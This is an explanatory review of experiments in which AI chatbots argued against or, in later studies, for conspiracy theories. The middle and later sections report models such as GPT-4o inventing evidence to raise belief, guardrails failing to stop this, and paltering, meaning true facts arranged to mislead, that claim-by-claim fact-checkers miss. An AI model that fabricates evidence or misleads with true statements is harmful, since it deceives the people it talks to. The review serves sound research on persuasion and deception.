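Relevant evidence therefore seems to be the main reason these conversations change beliefs. None of these experiments tested whether the evidence has to be true. *Just the facts* compared conversations that contained counterevidence with one that did not. A test of whether truth matters would have to compare accurate evidence with invented evidence that is just as specific and relevant.

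An AI might give someone who doubts the moon landings a figure for the radiation dose the astronauts received, and a made-up figure would look the same as a real one. If the person later says that the AI's evidence and logic persuaded them, they will be describing their experience honestly whether or not the figure was real.

Truth might still help a model persuade, because an invented fact may contradict something the participant remembers. But when Costello and colleagues later allowed models to lie, the models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

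### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Facts may also do less to change a belief that ties someone to a group. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told Nautilus that information alone shouldn't be expected to have a large effect on beliefs that connect people to their families, religions or political communities. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a good test because they are centuries old and often go with a prejudice that could make people want them to be true.

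In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested debunking by AI on antisemitic beliefs, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They asked 2,432 Americans about six antisemitic theories, including the claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. Half of the sample (1,224 people) rated at least one theory above the midpoint and went on to the experiment. In the debunking condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory the person had rated highest. The researchers instructed it to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding people.

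One comparison group discussed working from home with the AI. Another had the same conversation, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. This statement made it obvious what result the researchers wanted but gave participants no reason to change their minds. If participants in the debunking condition were only being polite, the statement should have lowered reported belief about as much as the debunking did.

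The age-old prejudice behind the six theories about Jews did not make them noticeably harder to debunk for the average participant. Belief in the debunking condition fell by 13.1 points more than in the control group, which is within the range of the two 2024 studies, and by 9.3 points more than among people who read the bare statement. The effect was somewhat weaker among people who believed most strongly in the six theories overall and among those who viewed Jews least favourably.

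Of the 1,224 participants, 896 answered a follow-up 35 to 44 days later. In the debunking condition, the average belief rating fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 immediately after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up. So 80% of the initial drop remained, compared with nearly 100% after two months in the 2024 experiment.

Rabb and colleagues also give a lower figure of 49%, which they got by using each person's immediate change in belief to predict their change from their starting rating a month later. According to the researchers, the two figures differ largely because belief in the control group also fell during the month. The 80% includes this drift, although the AI didn't cause it. If half of the original 13.1-point effect lasted, about 6 points would remain after five weeks.

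Even the 49% is approximate. Part of someone's immediate change may be small random variation in their ratings, which would not be expected to last whatever happened to their beliefs. People who were readier to change may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later ratings. A simpler comparison between the groups at follow-up still showed a significant effect on belief.

The researchers also tested whether correcting a false belief about Jews makes people like Jews more. On average, the conversation raised favourability by about one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. Many participants believed an antisemitic theory but had no great dislike of Jews to begin with. Among the 266 people who had rated Jews below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group (confidence interval 3.5 to 11.2).

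That result is encouraging, and the researchers had planned in advance to examine how the effect varied with initial favourability. It is less certain that the improvement lasted. Using their first method, the researchers estimated that 53% of it remained at the follow-up, but there was no significant difference in the simpler comparison between groups. The study may not have been able to detect one, because the subgroup had so few people and a smaller initial effect.

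### Election fraud

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election is a different kind of hard case because, for many Republicans, believing it is part of party loyalty. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. In one treatment, the AI tailored factual information to each participant's claim. In the other, it also tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Comparison groups had an unrelated conversation or read a simple statement that their claim was wrong.

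Both treatments lowered belief relative to both comparison groups, with no significant difference between the two treatments. If partisan identity were the main obstacle, an appeal to a person's values might have been expected to help, but it added no detectable benefit. This fits with what *Just the facts* found about evidence. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers, unlike in the study of antisemitism, but they weren't necessarily the easiest to persuade, because their ratings had the most room to fall.

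Conway's master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (2025), tested the same belief in a much smaller study. Fifteen people discussed the 2020 election with ChatGPT for three rounds, and 10 discussed musical genres. The median change was zero in both groups. Conway took this as support for the view that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in mistrust or partisan identity.

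The sample is far too small to support that conclusion. With groups of 15 and 10, the difference would have to exceed roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is larger than the effects in most of the bigger studies. A median of zero is also compatible with a real average effect if a minority of people change a lot. The practical problems in Conway's study are more informative. The AI sometimes drifted from its instructions or made unsupported claims, which made it hard to give everyone the same treatment and to earn participants' trust.

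### Events still unfolding

All of these theories are old enough that rebuttals could have been in a model's training data. New theories can do damage before any rebuttals exist. In 2020, for example, the false claim that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*).

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on theories about two events that had just happened. A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in July 2024, and within a week half of the Americans in a national survey had heard that the attack was staged. The first experiment began three days after the shooting and ended eight days later. In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist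 Charlie Kirk. Theories soon spread that the police were covering something up or that Israel was responsible, and the researchers ran a second experiment six to eight days after the killing.

| | Attack on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 789 | 1,982 |
| Classed as holding a conspiracy belief | 472 | 1,042 |
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Extra fall compared with an unrelated conversation | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
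| Extra fall compared with a list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with one of Google's Gemini models, which argued against conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions, and the other quarter read 15 fact-checked statements about the event with references to news organisations. The main analyses cover only people whose written views showed at least a possible conspiracy belief.

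Belief fell less than in 2024, but the participants were also less convinced at the start. In the Trump study, people whom a language model classed as "maybe" holding a conspiracy belief had an average rating of 48.5, just below the midpoint. The 2024 experiment admitted only people above the midpoint. The effect did not differ reliably by political party. The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump, perhaps because officials had explained so little by then. It increased trust in the official account of Kirk's death by 5.1 points compared with the control group.

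The researchers compared the AI's tactics with those in earlier conversations about older theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of the AI's sentences that used facts and reasoning was about ten percentage points lower. It spent more of the conversation urging caution while little was known, recommending reliable sources and asking what evidence would support the person's suspicion. In the Kirk conversations, where more information was available, its tactics were closer to those in the earlier conversations.

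This complicates the conclusion that facts are what change people's minds, but doesn't overturn it. An AI that knows very little about an event can still point out that a claim has no evidence behind it, and that counts as using facts and reasoning. These studies didn't vary the tactics experimentally, so they can't show whether the appeals to caution contributed anything. Costello and colleagues also suggest that the beliefs were easier to change because they were new and the believers had little evidence of their own.

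It is harder to know whether a fall in belief is an improvement when so few facts are available, and nobody outside the investigation knew the motive of the man who shot Trump. Gemini's replies also sometimes contained serious factual errors. In 34 conversations, they included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of the participants in those conversations were among the believers in the main analysis, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

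### Spillover to the next event

Both experiments had follow-ups, but these measured only spillover to other conspiracy theories, so they can't show how long the change in the original belief lasted.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found an armed man hiding on one of Trump's properties, and the researchers surveyed earlier participants about that incident. Among the 270 believers who responded, those who had been in the debunking condition had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The 2025 version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described these participants as half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event, which overstates the result. If 60% of a control group believed something, halving the odds would give 43%, whereas halving the likelihood would give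 30%. The researchers had not registered their analyses of the Trump study in advance either.

The follow-up to the Kirk study was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. It asked 872 believers about a mass shooting at a Michigan church two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The earlier debunking conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about the shooting (an estimated fall of 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.4). General belief in well-known conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than in the comparison groups, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

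Costello and colleagues also found that people whose belief in conspiracy theories about Kirk's death had fallen more were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories a month later. They call this suggestive, since something else about those people could explain both. A small spillover to other theories is plausible, and the 2024 experiment found one of about the same size. The evidence that debunking theories about one event protects people against theories about the next comes mainly from the Trump study.

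### Conversations compared with written text

Conversations need a willing participant and several minutes, but in the two studies of unfolding events they worked better than a list of facts. The list lowered belief by only about one point more than talking about cats and dogs did, whereas the debunking conversation lowered it by about seven. In the study of antisemitic theories, the AI also did much better than a bare statement that the belief was a conspiracy theory.

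These were fairly weak comparisons. The bare statement contained no evidence, and the list gave everybody the same facts about the event without addressing their particular theory. A well-written article that argued against the most common theories would be a harder test. In the Trump study, dropout also makes the comparison with the list less certain, because 32 people left the debunking conversation before finishing and nobody left while reading the list. The researchers assumed that those who left hadn't changed their beliefs. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the researchers couldn't conclusively rule out that the list had worked as well as the conversation.

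In two studies on other subjects, chatbots were no more persuasive than written material. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* cites a 2022 study by Altay and colleagues in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food had no more effect than a plain list of the same arguments. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with standard public health material in a trial of 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the vaccine for HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Talking to a chatbot made them more willing to vaccinate their children in the short term, but no more so than reading the standard material.

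The written material may even have had a more lasting effect than the chatbot. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, an account from the researchers' university, reports that after 45 days, parents who had read the material were more willing to vaccinate than those who had talked to a chatbot or received nothing. The researchers caution that the trial set a minimum reading time, and that parents might read less carefully at home.

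One likely reason for the difference is that conspiracy believers' reasons vary more from person to person than parents' worries about a vaccine. Many parents probably share the same few worries, which a good leaflet can answer. But when Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims people made in support of the theory that white Americans are being deliberately replaced, 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. A leaflet would have to leave most of those unanswered, while an AI can respond to whichever one the person raises. No experiment has yet shown that this is why conversations do better, because those that compared them with text changed the tailoring, length and amount of argument together.

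### How independent the repeats are

All of these repeats except Conway's small thesis found that debunking conversations lower belief in conspiracy theories. They used models from three companies, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4. But Costello, Pennycook or Rand helped to write every debunking study described here except Ballot's, Conway's and the one with the questioning chatbot. Their list of publications, *Human-AI dialogue research*, includes further working papers on climate change, HPV vaccination and attitudes to Muslims.

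Studies by the same team usually share software, instructions and recruitment methods, so a flaw in any of these could affect several studies at once. Even careful researchers can make such mistakes, as the errors in the 2024 paper's screening code and data files show. The study by Ballot and colleagues is therefore more valuable than its size suggests, although it adapted the original instructions and followed the original design. In its AI-label group, the closest match to the 2024 experiment, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group (confidence interval 5.4 to 10.4), compared with 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19 in the original paper. The effect was clearly present but probably smaller. This may be partly because the AI was instructed to keep its messages as short as possible, and partly because participants were hostile to the vaccine.

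## The same method used to promote conspiracy theories

All of these experiments had an AI argue against a doubtful belief. Testing whether an AI can also talk people into one requires both kinds of conversation with the same kind of participant. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reported such a comparison in January, with three experiments and 2,724 Americans. The July revision, which has a new title, a fourth experiment and some slightly different figures, is the source of the results below. Studies 1 and 2 are the simplest tests in the series.

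### Choosing people who were unsure

The 2024 participants started with an average belief rating above 80, which left an AI little room to raise it. The 2026 studies therefore admitted only people who were unsure, with ratings between 25 and 75. Participants gave reasons for both believing and doubting their theory. A language model checked their answers for ambivalence, and people who failed got feedback and one more try. The researchers told the model to let borderline cases through and to use the everyday idea of a conspiracy theory, so something like a sighting of Bigfoot could pass.

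Software assigned people to the promoting or the debunking condition, with equal odds, only after these checks. Dropout after assignment did not differ between the groups, so any sizeable gap between their later ratings is probably due to whether the AI argued for or against the conspiracy theory.

Studies 1 and 2 therefore reveal little about people with settled opinions. An AI that can raise someone's belief from 50 to 64 may be unable to raise a firm sceptic's from 5 to 19. Undecided people are a natural audience for propaganda, but they are probably also the easiest to persuade in either direction. Everyone also discussed a theory they already knew, so the studies can't show what happens when an AI introduces someone to an unfamiliar theory.

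### The conversations and their effects

The researchers gave the AI the same instructions in both conditions, except for which side to argue, and allowed it to make up evidence in both. The studies therefore compare an AI arguing for a conclusion that is usually true with an AI arguing for one that is usually false, rather than an honest AI with a dishonest one. The debunking AI also made some false claims, though fewer than the promoting AI.

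As in 2024, the participant's description of the theory was the first message. People could send up to ten messages and stop after two. On average they sent four or five, about 120 words in all, and the AI wrote many times more. The consent form warned everyone that the information in the study might not be accurate.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Model | GPT-4o with its refusals removed | Standard GPT-4o |
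| Average length of the AI's side | About 820 words | About 1,250 words |
| Median conversation time | 5.2 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Rise in belief, promoting condition | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall in belief, debunking condition | 12.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Resulting gap between the conditions | 25.7 points | 24.8 points |

The AI that promoted conspiracy theories clearly persuaded people. Five minutes of conversation left similar people about 25 points apart, depending only on which side the AI had argued. In the debunking condition, belief fell by about as much as in the two 2024 studies (16.8 and 12.3 points), although participants here started much lower on the scale.

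The title of the January version, which refers to convincing people "to believe conspiracies", slightly overstates the effect on the average participant. Someone who started at 50 and rose by the average amount in Study 1 would finish at about 64, between uncertain and fairly confident. The average believer in 2024 finished at about 65 after a successful debunking. An AI can therefore bring people to about the same rating by weakening a belief or by strengthening one, and the person isn't sure in either case.

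Study 2 tested whether a model's ordinary guardrails would prevent this, and they didn't. OpenAI's standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories when the researchers instructed it to, and it raised belief by 11.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the version with its refusals removed. That difference could easily be chance, and even a larger one would be hard to interpret, because the studies recruited separate groups of people and the standard model wrote about 50% more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and not all newer models behave this way.

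### What "no significant difference" means

The promoting and debunking effects did not differ significantly in either study. The promoting effect was 1.5 points larger in Study 1, and the debunking effect was 1.0 point larger in Study 2. A difference is statistically significant when a gap that large would seldom arise by chance if the two effects were equal. In studies of this size, gaps this small would arise quite often if the effects were equal, but also if one direction worked slightly better, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the effects are equal.

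A confidence interval for the difference is more informative because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The published results of the team's third experiment imply that individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If changes were equally spread out in the first two experiments, the intervals would be roughly as follows.

| | Average difference | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
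|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Promoting ahead by 1.5 points | Debunking ahead by 1 to promoting ahead by 4 |
| Study 2 | Debunking ahead by 1.0 point | Debunking ahead by 4 to promoting ahead by 2 |
| Both combined | Promoting ahead by 0.4 points | Debunking ahead by 1.5 to promoting ahead by 2.4 |

The combined row assumes that the true difference was the same in both studies, which need not hold, since the models were different.

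These results make it very unlikely that debunking has a large advantage over promoting in the average immediate change in belief. If debunking moved people 50% further than promoting did, it would have been ahead by about six points, which is outside all three intervals. A one-point advantage for debunking would fit the data well, and so would a slightly larger advantage for promoting. The two directions can be treated as equal if differences under five points are unimportant, but neither study alone justifies this if a two-point difference matters.

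The lack of a control group adds uncertainty that these intervals don't include. If ratings would have fallen by one point without the conversations, promoting had the larger effect, by 3.5 points in Study 1 and one point in Study 2. If they would have risen by one point, debunking had the larger effect, slightly in Study 1 and by three points in Study 2.

In their 2024 control groups, Costello and colleagues found that ratings fell by about 1 and 2.5 points. These falls are tiny compared with the effect of either AI, but not compared with the difference between the two effects. The 2024 participants had qualified by giving high ratings, which tend to drift down. The 2026 participants qualified with middling ratings, which are less likely to drift in one particular direction, so their drift may well have been smaller, though nobody measured it.

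A general drift in belief can't explain the gap of about 25 points between the conditions, because it would move both groups by the same amount. The studies are therefore very strong evidence that it matters whether the AI argues for or against a conspiracy theory, but weaker evidence of how much of the gap comes from promoting and how much from debunking.

### Equal averages, unequal changes

Although the averages don't show it, large changes were more common in the debunking condition, where 16% of participants moved 40 points or more towards the AI's side, compared with 7% in the promoting condition. This gap of nine percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with groups the size of those in Study 2, its margin of error would be only about four.

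Two groups can have the same average change even if one has more than twice as many large changes, as long as changes among everyone else offset the difference. The following example uses the real shares of people with large changes, but the average size of a large change is invented. Both groups have an average change of 12.5 points.

| Per 100 participants | Debunking | Promoting |
|---|---|---|
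| People with a large change | 16 | 7 |
| Their average change (invented) | 50 points | 50 points |
| Their combined change | 800 points | 350 points |
| Everyone else | 84 | 93 |
| Combined change of everyone else | 450 points | 900 points |
| Average change of everyone else | 5.4 points | 9.7 points |

In this example, a typical person outside the large-change group moves nearly twice as far in the promoting condition as in the debunking condition. Part of the pattern doesn't depend on the invented number. If the 16% in the debunking condition had each moved only 40 points, the minimum for a large change, they would have contributed 6.4 points to that condition's average, about half of the whole effect. The 7% in the promoting condition would have contributed 2.8 points, less than a quarter of the effect there. Debunking seems to have worked by greatly changing the beliefs of a minority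 of people, while promoting relied more on smaller shifts.

A fall of 40 points is a real change of opinion in this sample. Nobody started at 75 or above, so everyone who fell that far finished below 35, and anyone who fell that far from 50 finished at 10 or lower. The researchers see this as a possible sign that truth has an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of belief, though they say more research is needed to confirm it.

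There are at least two other explanations. One is that the scale limits how far ratings can move. A person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but not rise by 40, and the reverse is true for a person who starts at 35. If more participants started above the midpoint than below it, more had room for a large fall than for a large rise. This could account for some of the gap, although the starting ratings would have to be quite lopsided to account for all of it.

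The other explanation is that a theory may be easier to refute decisively than to prove. If a theory depends on an official having been in Dallas on a particular day, a record placing the official in London refutes it, while a record placing the official in Dallas only leaves it possible. An AI arguing against a conspiracy theory could then change some people's minds dramatically, while an AI arguing for one would mostly make people more suspicious. In that case, the advantage would come from arguing against a claim, and an AI arguing against a true claim would have it too.

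The scarcity of large rises in belief is reassuring if only near-certain believers are likely to harass someone or set fire to a phone mast. But if the harm comes from many people becoming slightly more doubtful about, say, a vaccine, many moderate shifts could do as much damage as a few large ones.

### How people rated the AI

After the conversation, participants rated the AI that had tried to persuade them. They scored its arguments from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong), rated from 1 to 10 how much of the information was new to them, and said how collaborative or adversarial it seemed. Participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, and they found it more informative and more collaborative.

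Some of this may follow from the set-up. Each conversation opened with the participant's description of a conspiracy theory, which the promoting AI could start by building on, whereas the debunking AI had to start by disputing it. Participants were unsure about their theories, so neither AI was attacking a firmly held belief, but agreement is still likely to feel more cooperative. The result for new information is even less surprising, because many people will have heard the usual objections to a famous theory, while evidence that an AI has just made up is new to everybody.

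Participants also rated, before and after the conversation, how far they agreed on a seven-point scale that they generally trusted AI technologies like ChatGPT. Their trust increased more in the promoting condition than in the debunking condition. They gave the second rating before learning that the AI might have lied to them. The AI that was more often wrong therefore increased trust in AI more, which suggests that users may not learn from experience which chatbots to rely on.

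The ratings are a poor guide to which AI changed people's minds more. Participants rated the promoting AI more favorably, but its average effect was about the same and it produced fewer than half as many large changes. They also gave their ratings after any change in belief, so someone whose belief had just risen may have called the arguments strong for that reason. The ratings therefore can't establish that people changed their minds because they liked the AI.

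### Effects on other conspiracy beliefs

To test whether the AI's influence extended beyond the theory discussed, the researchers asked participants before and after the conversation about 15 general statements from a standard questionnaire on conspiracy thinking. The statements cover ideas such as secret groups and government cover-ups rather than particular events. Afterward, people who had heard an AI argue for a theory held more conspiratorial views in general than people who had heard an AI argue against one.

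The 2026 experiment had no control group, so it is hard to tell whether promoting conspiracy theories raised general conspiracy thinking, debunking them lowered it, or both. In the 2024 experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories rose slightly among people who had discussed an unrelated subject. A similar rise in 2026 would make promoting one theory appear to increase belief in others even if it had no such effect.

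In all three experiments with GPT-4o, debunking was weaker relative to promoting among people who scored high on general conspiracy thinking at the start. The rough equality of the two directions is thus an average over different sorts of people, and promoting may well be more effective than debunking for those most prone to conspiracy thinking. These analyses were exploratory, but a pattern that appears three times is less likely to be due to chance. A similar result for political ideology appeared only in Study 1. Initial trust in AI didn't consistently favour either direction.

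### Are conspiracy theories a fair test of truth?

Nearly all of the focal beliefs were false, so the debunking AI was usually arguing for the truth, and the occasional real conspiracy can't have changed the averages much. Some of the theories are unsettled, though. A common one across the experiments was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and an AI that raises someone's belief in it from 45 to 58 hasn't obviously misled them.

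A more serious problem is that when the AI argued for the truth, it was nearly always disputing a claim. Suppose arguing for the truth adds three points of persuasion, and supporting a claim rather than disputing it also adds three. The debunking AI would gain three points from truth and the promoting AI three from its role, so their effects would be equal even though truth had an advantage. If disputing were the easier role, the equal averages would mean that falsehood had the advantage. Experiments could separate the effects of truth and role by having an AI argue for and against both true and false claims.

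Participants rated one-sentence summaries, a few of which stated the official account instead of the conspiracy theory. For those summaries, a higher rating meant less belief in the theory, so the researchers reversed the scores before calculating the results.

### One country, one session

All the participants were American adults recruited from an online marketplace for survey respondents, and they had to use a desktop or laptop computer. Their average age was about 59 in both studies, well above the average for American adults, and more than 85% were white. Their political views covered the whole range and averaged near the middle. The marketplace supplies many careless respondents and some bots, so the researchers screened people heavily. Stricter and looser screening produced essentially the same main results, which is good evidence that the results don't depend on one screening rule.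 It doesn't show how younger people, phone users or people in other countries would respond.

Participants may also have tried to please the researchers, since in either condition they could easily tell which way the AI was arguing. If politeness added four points to the change in both groups, the difference in points between promoting and debunking would stay the same, but each real effect would be about a third smaller than it looks. In 2024, a follow-up two months later partly addressed this concern. Here, the promoting group had a corrective conversation before leaving, so the only measure of promotion's effect is a rating given minutes after the AI had made its case, before participants had time to think it over, look anything up or talk to someone who disagreed.

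## Allowing the AI only true statements

In Studies 1 and 2, the AI could make up evidence, and it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Costello and colleagues removed that permission in Study 3. They had 818 people talk to the same standard GPT-4o as in Study 2, but told the model in both conditions that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for factual accuracy as well as successful persuasion. This truth constraint should hamper a promoting AI more than a debunking one, unless the promoting AI can persuade people without inventing anything.

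The researchers did not preregister Study 3. They reused the registered design and main analysis of Study 2 and chose the new instruction before collecting any data, but they label all the results exploratory. They also recruited new participants, whose average age was 48, compared with 59 in Study 2. Comparing the two studies is therefore less reliable than comparing two randomly assigned groups. However, debunking worked about equally well in both studies, which suggests that the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

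### How the fact-check worked

To find out whether the model obeyed the instruction, the researchers fact-checked its side of the conversations automatically, in four steps:

1. A small OpenAI model split each of the AI's messages into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. The same model sorted the claims into six categories, and the researchers kept only those specific enough to check. "Governments keep secrets" would be too vague, but a claim that the army ran a particular test in a particular year would stay.
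3. The model labelled each remaining claim as supporting or opposing the focal belief. The accuracy figures cover only claims that supported the side the AI was supposed to argue, of which a typical conversation had 10 to 20.
4. Sonar Pro, a model made by Perplexity that can search the web, gave each claim a score from 0 (false) to 100 (true). This is the claim accuracy score, and the researchers counted anything below 40 as false.

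The researchers checked about 95,700 claims from the first three studies this way and cite earlier work in which Sonar Pro's verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| | Study 2, free to invent evidence | Study 3, truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| False claims by the promoting AI | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief, promoting condition | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief, debunking condition | 12.9 points | About 11 points |

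The model mostly followed the instruction to make only true statements. In a conversation with 15 relevant claims, the promoting AI would have made about one false claim, down from three or four. But even in Study 2, when it was allowed to lie, more than three quarters of its claims were not false. Its case was already largely accurate, so it could still make a substantial case without the false claims.

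### Why promotion became weaker

The constraint cut the average effect of promotion by more than half. One of the two reasons is that the model did not try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was meant to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, at least as much as in the debunking condition.

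The 4.55-point average therefore combines a majority of conversations that raised belief with a minority that lowered it. If *x* is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then:

0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

The minority lowered the average by about 2.1 points, so *x* is about 7.8. This means GPT-4o was about two thirds as effective as the unconstrained model when it did argue for the theory under the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues calculated 64% from the full data.

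This estimate is rough because the 4.55 is adjusted for participants' starting beliefs, while the 14.4 comes from only about 60 people and seems to be a simple average. The confidence interval for the 14.4-point fall is 7.9 to 21.0 points, which would put *x* anywhere from 6.7 to 9.0.

By the same figures, promotion lost about 7.4 points between the two studies, around four because the model was less persuasive when it tried and a little over three because it sometimes didn't try or argued the other way. The two causes mattered about equally by this calculation, although the paper attributes the loss "largely" to the model not complying.

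The conversations in which the model complied may also have involved more plausible theories, since those are easier to support with facts. To allow for this, the researchers identified the debunking conversations about theories that the model would have agreed to promote, and compared promotion only with those. Promotion was still weaker than debunking, by 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This is some evidence that truth has an advantage when both sides have to stick to the facts, but the interval only just excludes zero and the analysis was exploratory.

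An automated judge also used only the first substantive message to decide whether the model had complied. If the model began by supporting a theory and later drifted into debunking it, the conversation would still count as compliant, which would make honest promotion look weaker than it is.

### Misleading people with true statements

A participant in Study 1 was unsure about the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. The AI told this person about purportedly classified documents and independent laboratory tests, and the participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99. An AI under a truth constraint couldn't invent the documents, but it might say something like this instead:

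| True statement | What it suggests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the 1950s the US Army secretly released a chemical powder over American cities. | The government is still doing it. | The army was studying how a germ attack would spread, and the tests ended decades ago. |
| Scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. | Someone has already started. | A published proposal is not evidence of a secret programme. |
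| Laboratories have found aluminium and barium in rainwater. | Aircraft put them there. | Both metals are common in soil and dust. |
| The trails behind aircraft can last for hours and spread across the sky. | Ordinary exhaust would vanish. | The trails are mostly ice crystals, which last a long time in cold, humid air. |

Every statement in the first column of this invented example is true, but together they point to a false conclusion. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying and from passively leaving something out. A palterer leaves things out, but also chooses and arranges true statements so that the listener draws the wrong conclusion.

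Costello and colleagues think the promoting AI in Study 3 was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support. Conspiracy theories suit this technique well because governments have kept secrets, official records have gaps, and an AI can draw on thousands of such facts to pick the few that fit a person's suspicion.

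Belief also rose in the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. In Study 2, these conversations were almost exactly as persuasive as the average one.

That result shows that an AI can successfully promote a theory without filling the conversation with falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out that the false claims helped persuade people. A conversation can average a high accuracy score and still contain an important lie. If 14 claims scored 95 and one invented document scored 5, the average would still be 89. The researchers also didn't assign accuracy at random. The model may have been most accurate when the theory had some truth in it, in which case some of the rise in belief may have been reasonable.

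If accurate conversations were as persuasive as others in Study 2, it is not obvious why the truth constraint weakened promotion even when the model complied. Perhaps a model told to be truthful also adds caveats, mentions opposing evidence or sounds less certain. Study 3 changed the whole instruction at once, so it can't separate these effects from the loss of invented evidence.

### Why checking each claim is not enough

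The automated fact-check would probably give all four statements about aircraft high scores. A direct claim that the government was spraying people would get a low score, but the AI could leave participants to reach that conclusion themselves. Even a sentence such as "these programmes make the official explanation hard to accept" might avoid a low score, because the second step of the fact-check sets inferences aside. The 5.9% therefore measures how often the promoting AI said something false in support of the theory, and is a poor measure of how often it misled people.

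Checking claims one at a time can miss how a text misleads as a whole. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) pointed out that a system producing only true statements could mislead by picking the facts that suit one side. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, adds that splitting a text into claims may lose what the text implies, even if it preserves what the text states.

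*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automated checkers can detect true statements arranged to mislead. A language model retold summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order, so that the story changed. In one example, Mike's violence came before Amy left him and went out with another man. The altered version put the outing first, which made it seem to have provoked the violence. FactScore, which checks a text fact by fact, scored 50.45 at telling the accurate summaries from the altered ones, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect checker 100. The best checker, which assessed each text as a whole, scored only 64.23. These checkers used models that are now old, and a current one might do better, but a checker that looks at each fact separately still could not detect the changed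 order.

Developers also have few tests for true statements that mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 tested for made-up content, nine for omissions, and only three touched on misleading true statements.

A better check would start from the facts a listener needs and examine how the AI handled each one. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this. It breaks a task's background information into single facts, weights each by importance, and scores how far the AI's answer omitted, distorted, dodged or obscured it. The system detected deception better than existing methods on two benchmarks. In the aircraft example, it could catch the AI leaving out that the trails are ice. But someone would first have to supply the relevant facts, which is harder for an open conversation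 about any theory a participant chooses than for a task that comes with background material.

Paltering could also affect how long a false belief lasts. Someone who searches for an invented document will find no trace of it and may start to doubt the rest of what the AI said, whereas someone who looks up the army's tests will find that they happened, which could strengthen the false belief. Correction would also have to change. The AI in the corrective conversation was instructed to rebut each false claim, but after a conversation containing only true statements, it would have to supply the missing context instead. Study 3 had no follow-up, so it can't show whether beliefs based on true statements last longer.

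### Who can remove the constraint

The truth constraint in Study 3 was a few lines in a system prompt. The operator, meaning the company or person who writes the prompt, can delete those lines, and Study 2 shows roughly what happens without them. Costello and colleagues therefore present the constraint as a proof of concept, not as protection against someone determined to misuse a model. It could still help when an operator wants an honest chatbot but users push it to support a theory. Study 3 is only a mild test of this, because its participants were unsure about their theories and had no particular reason to make the AI break its rules.

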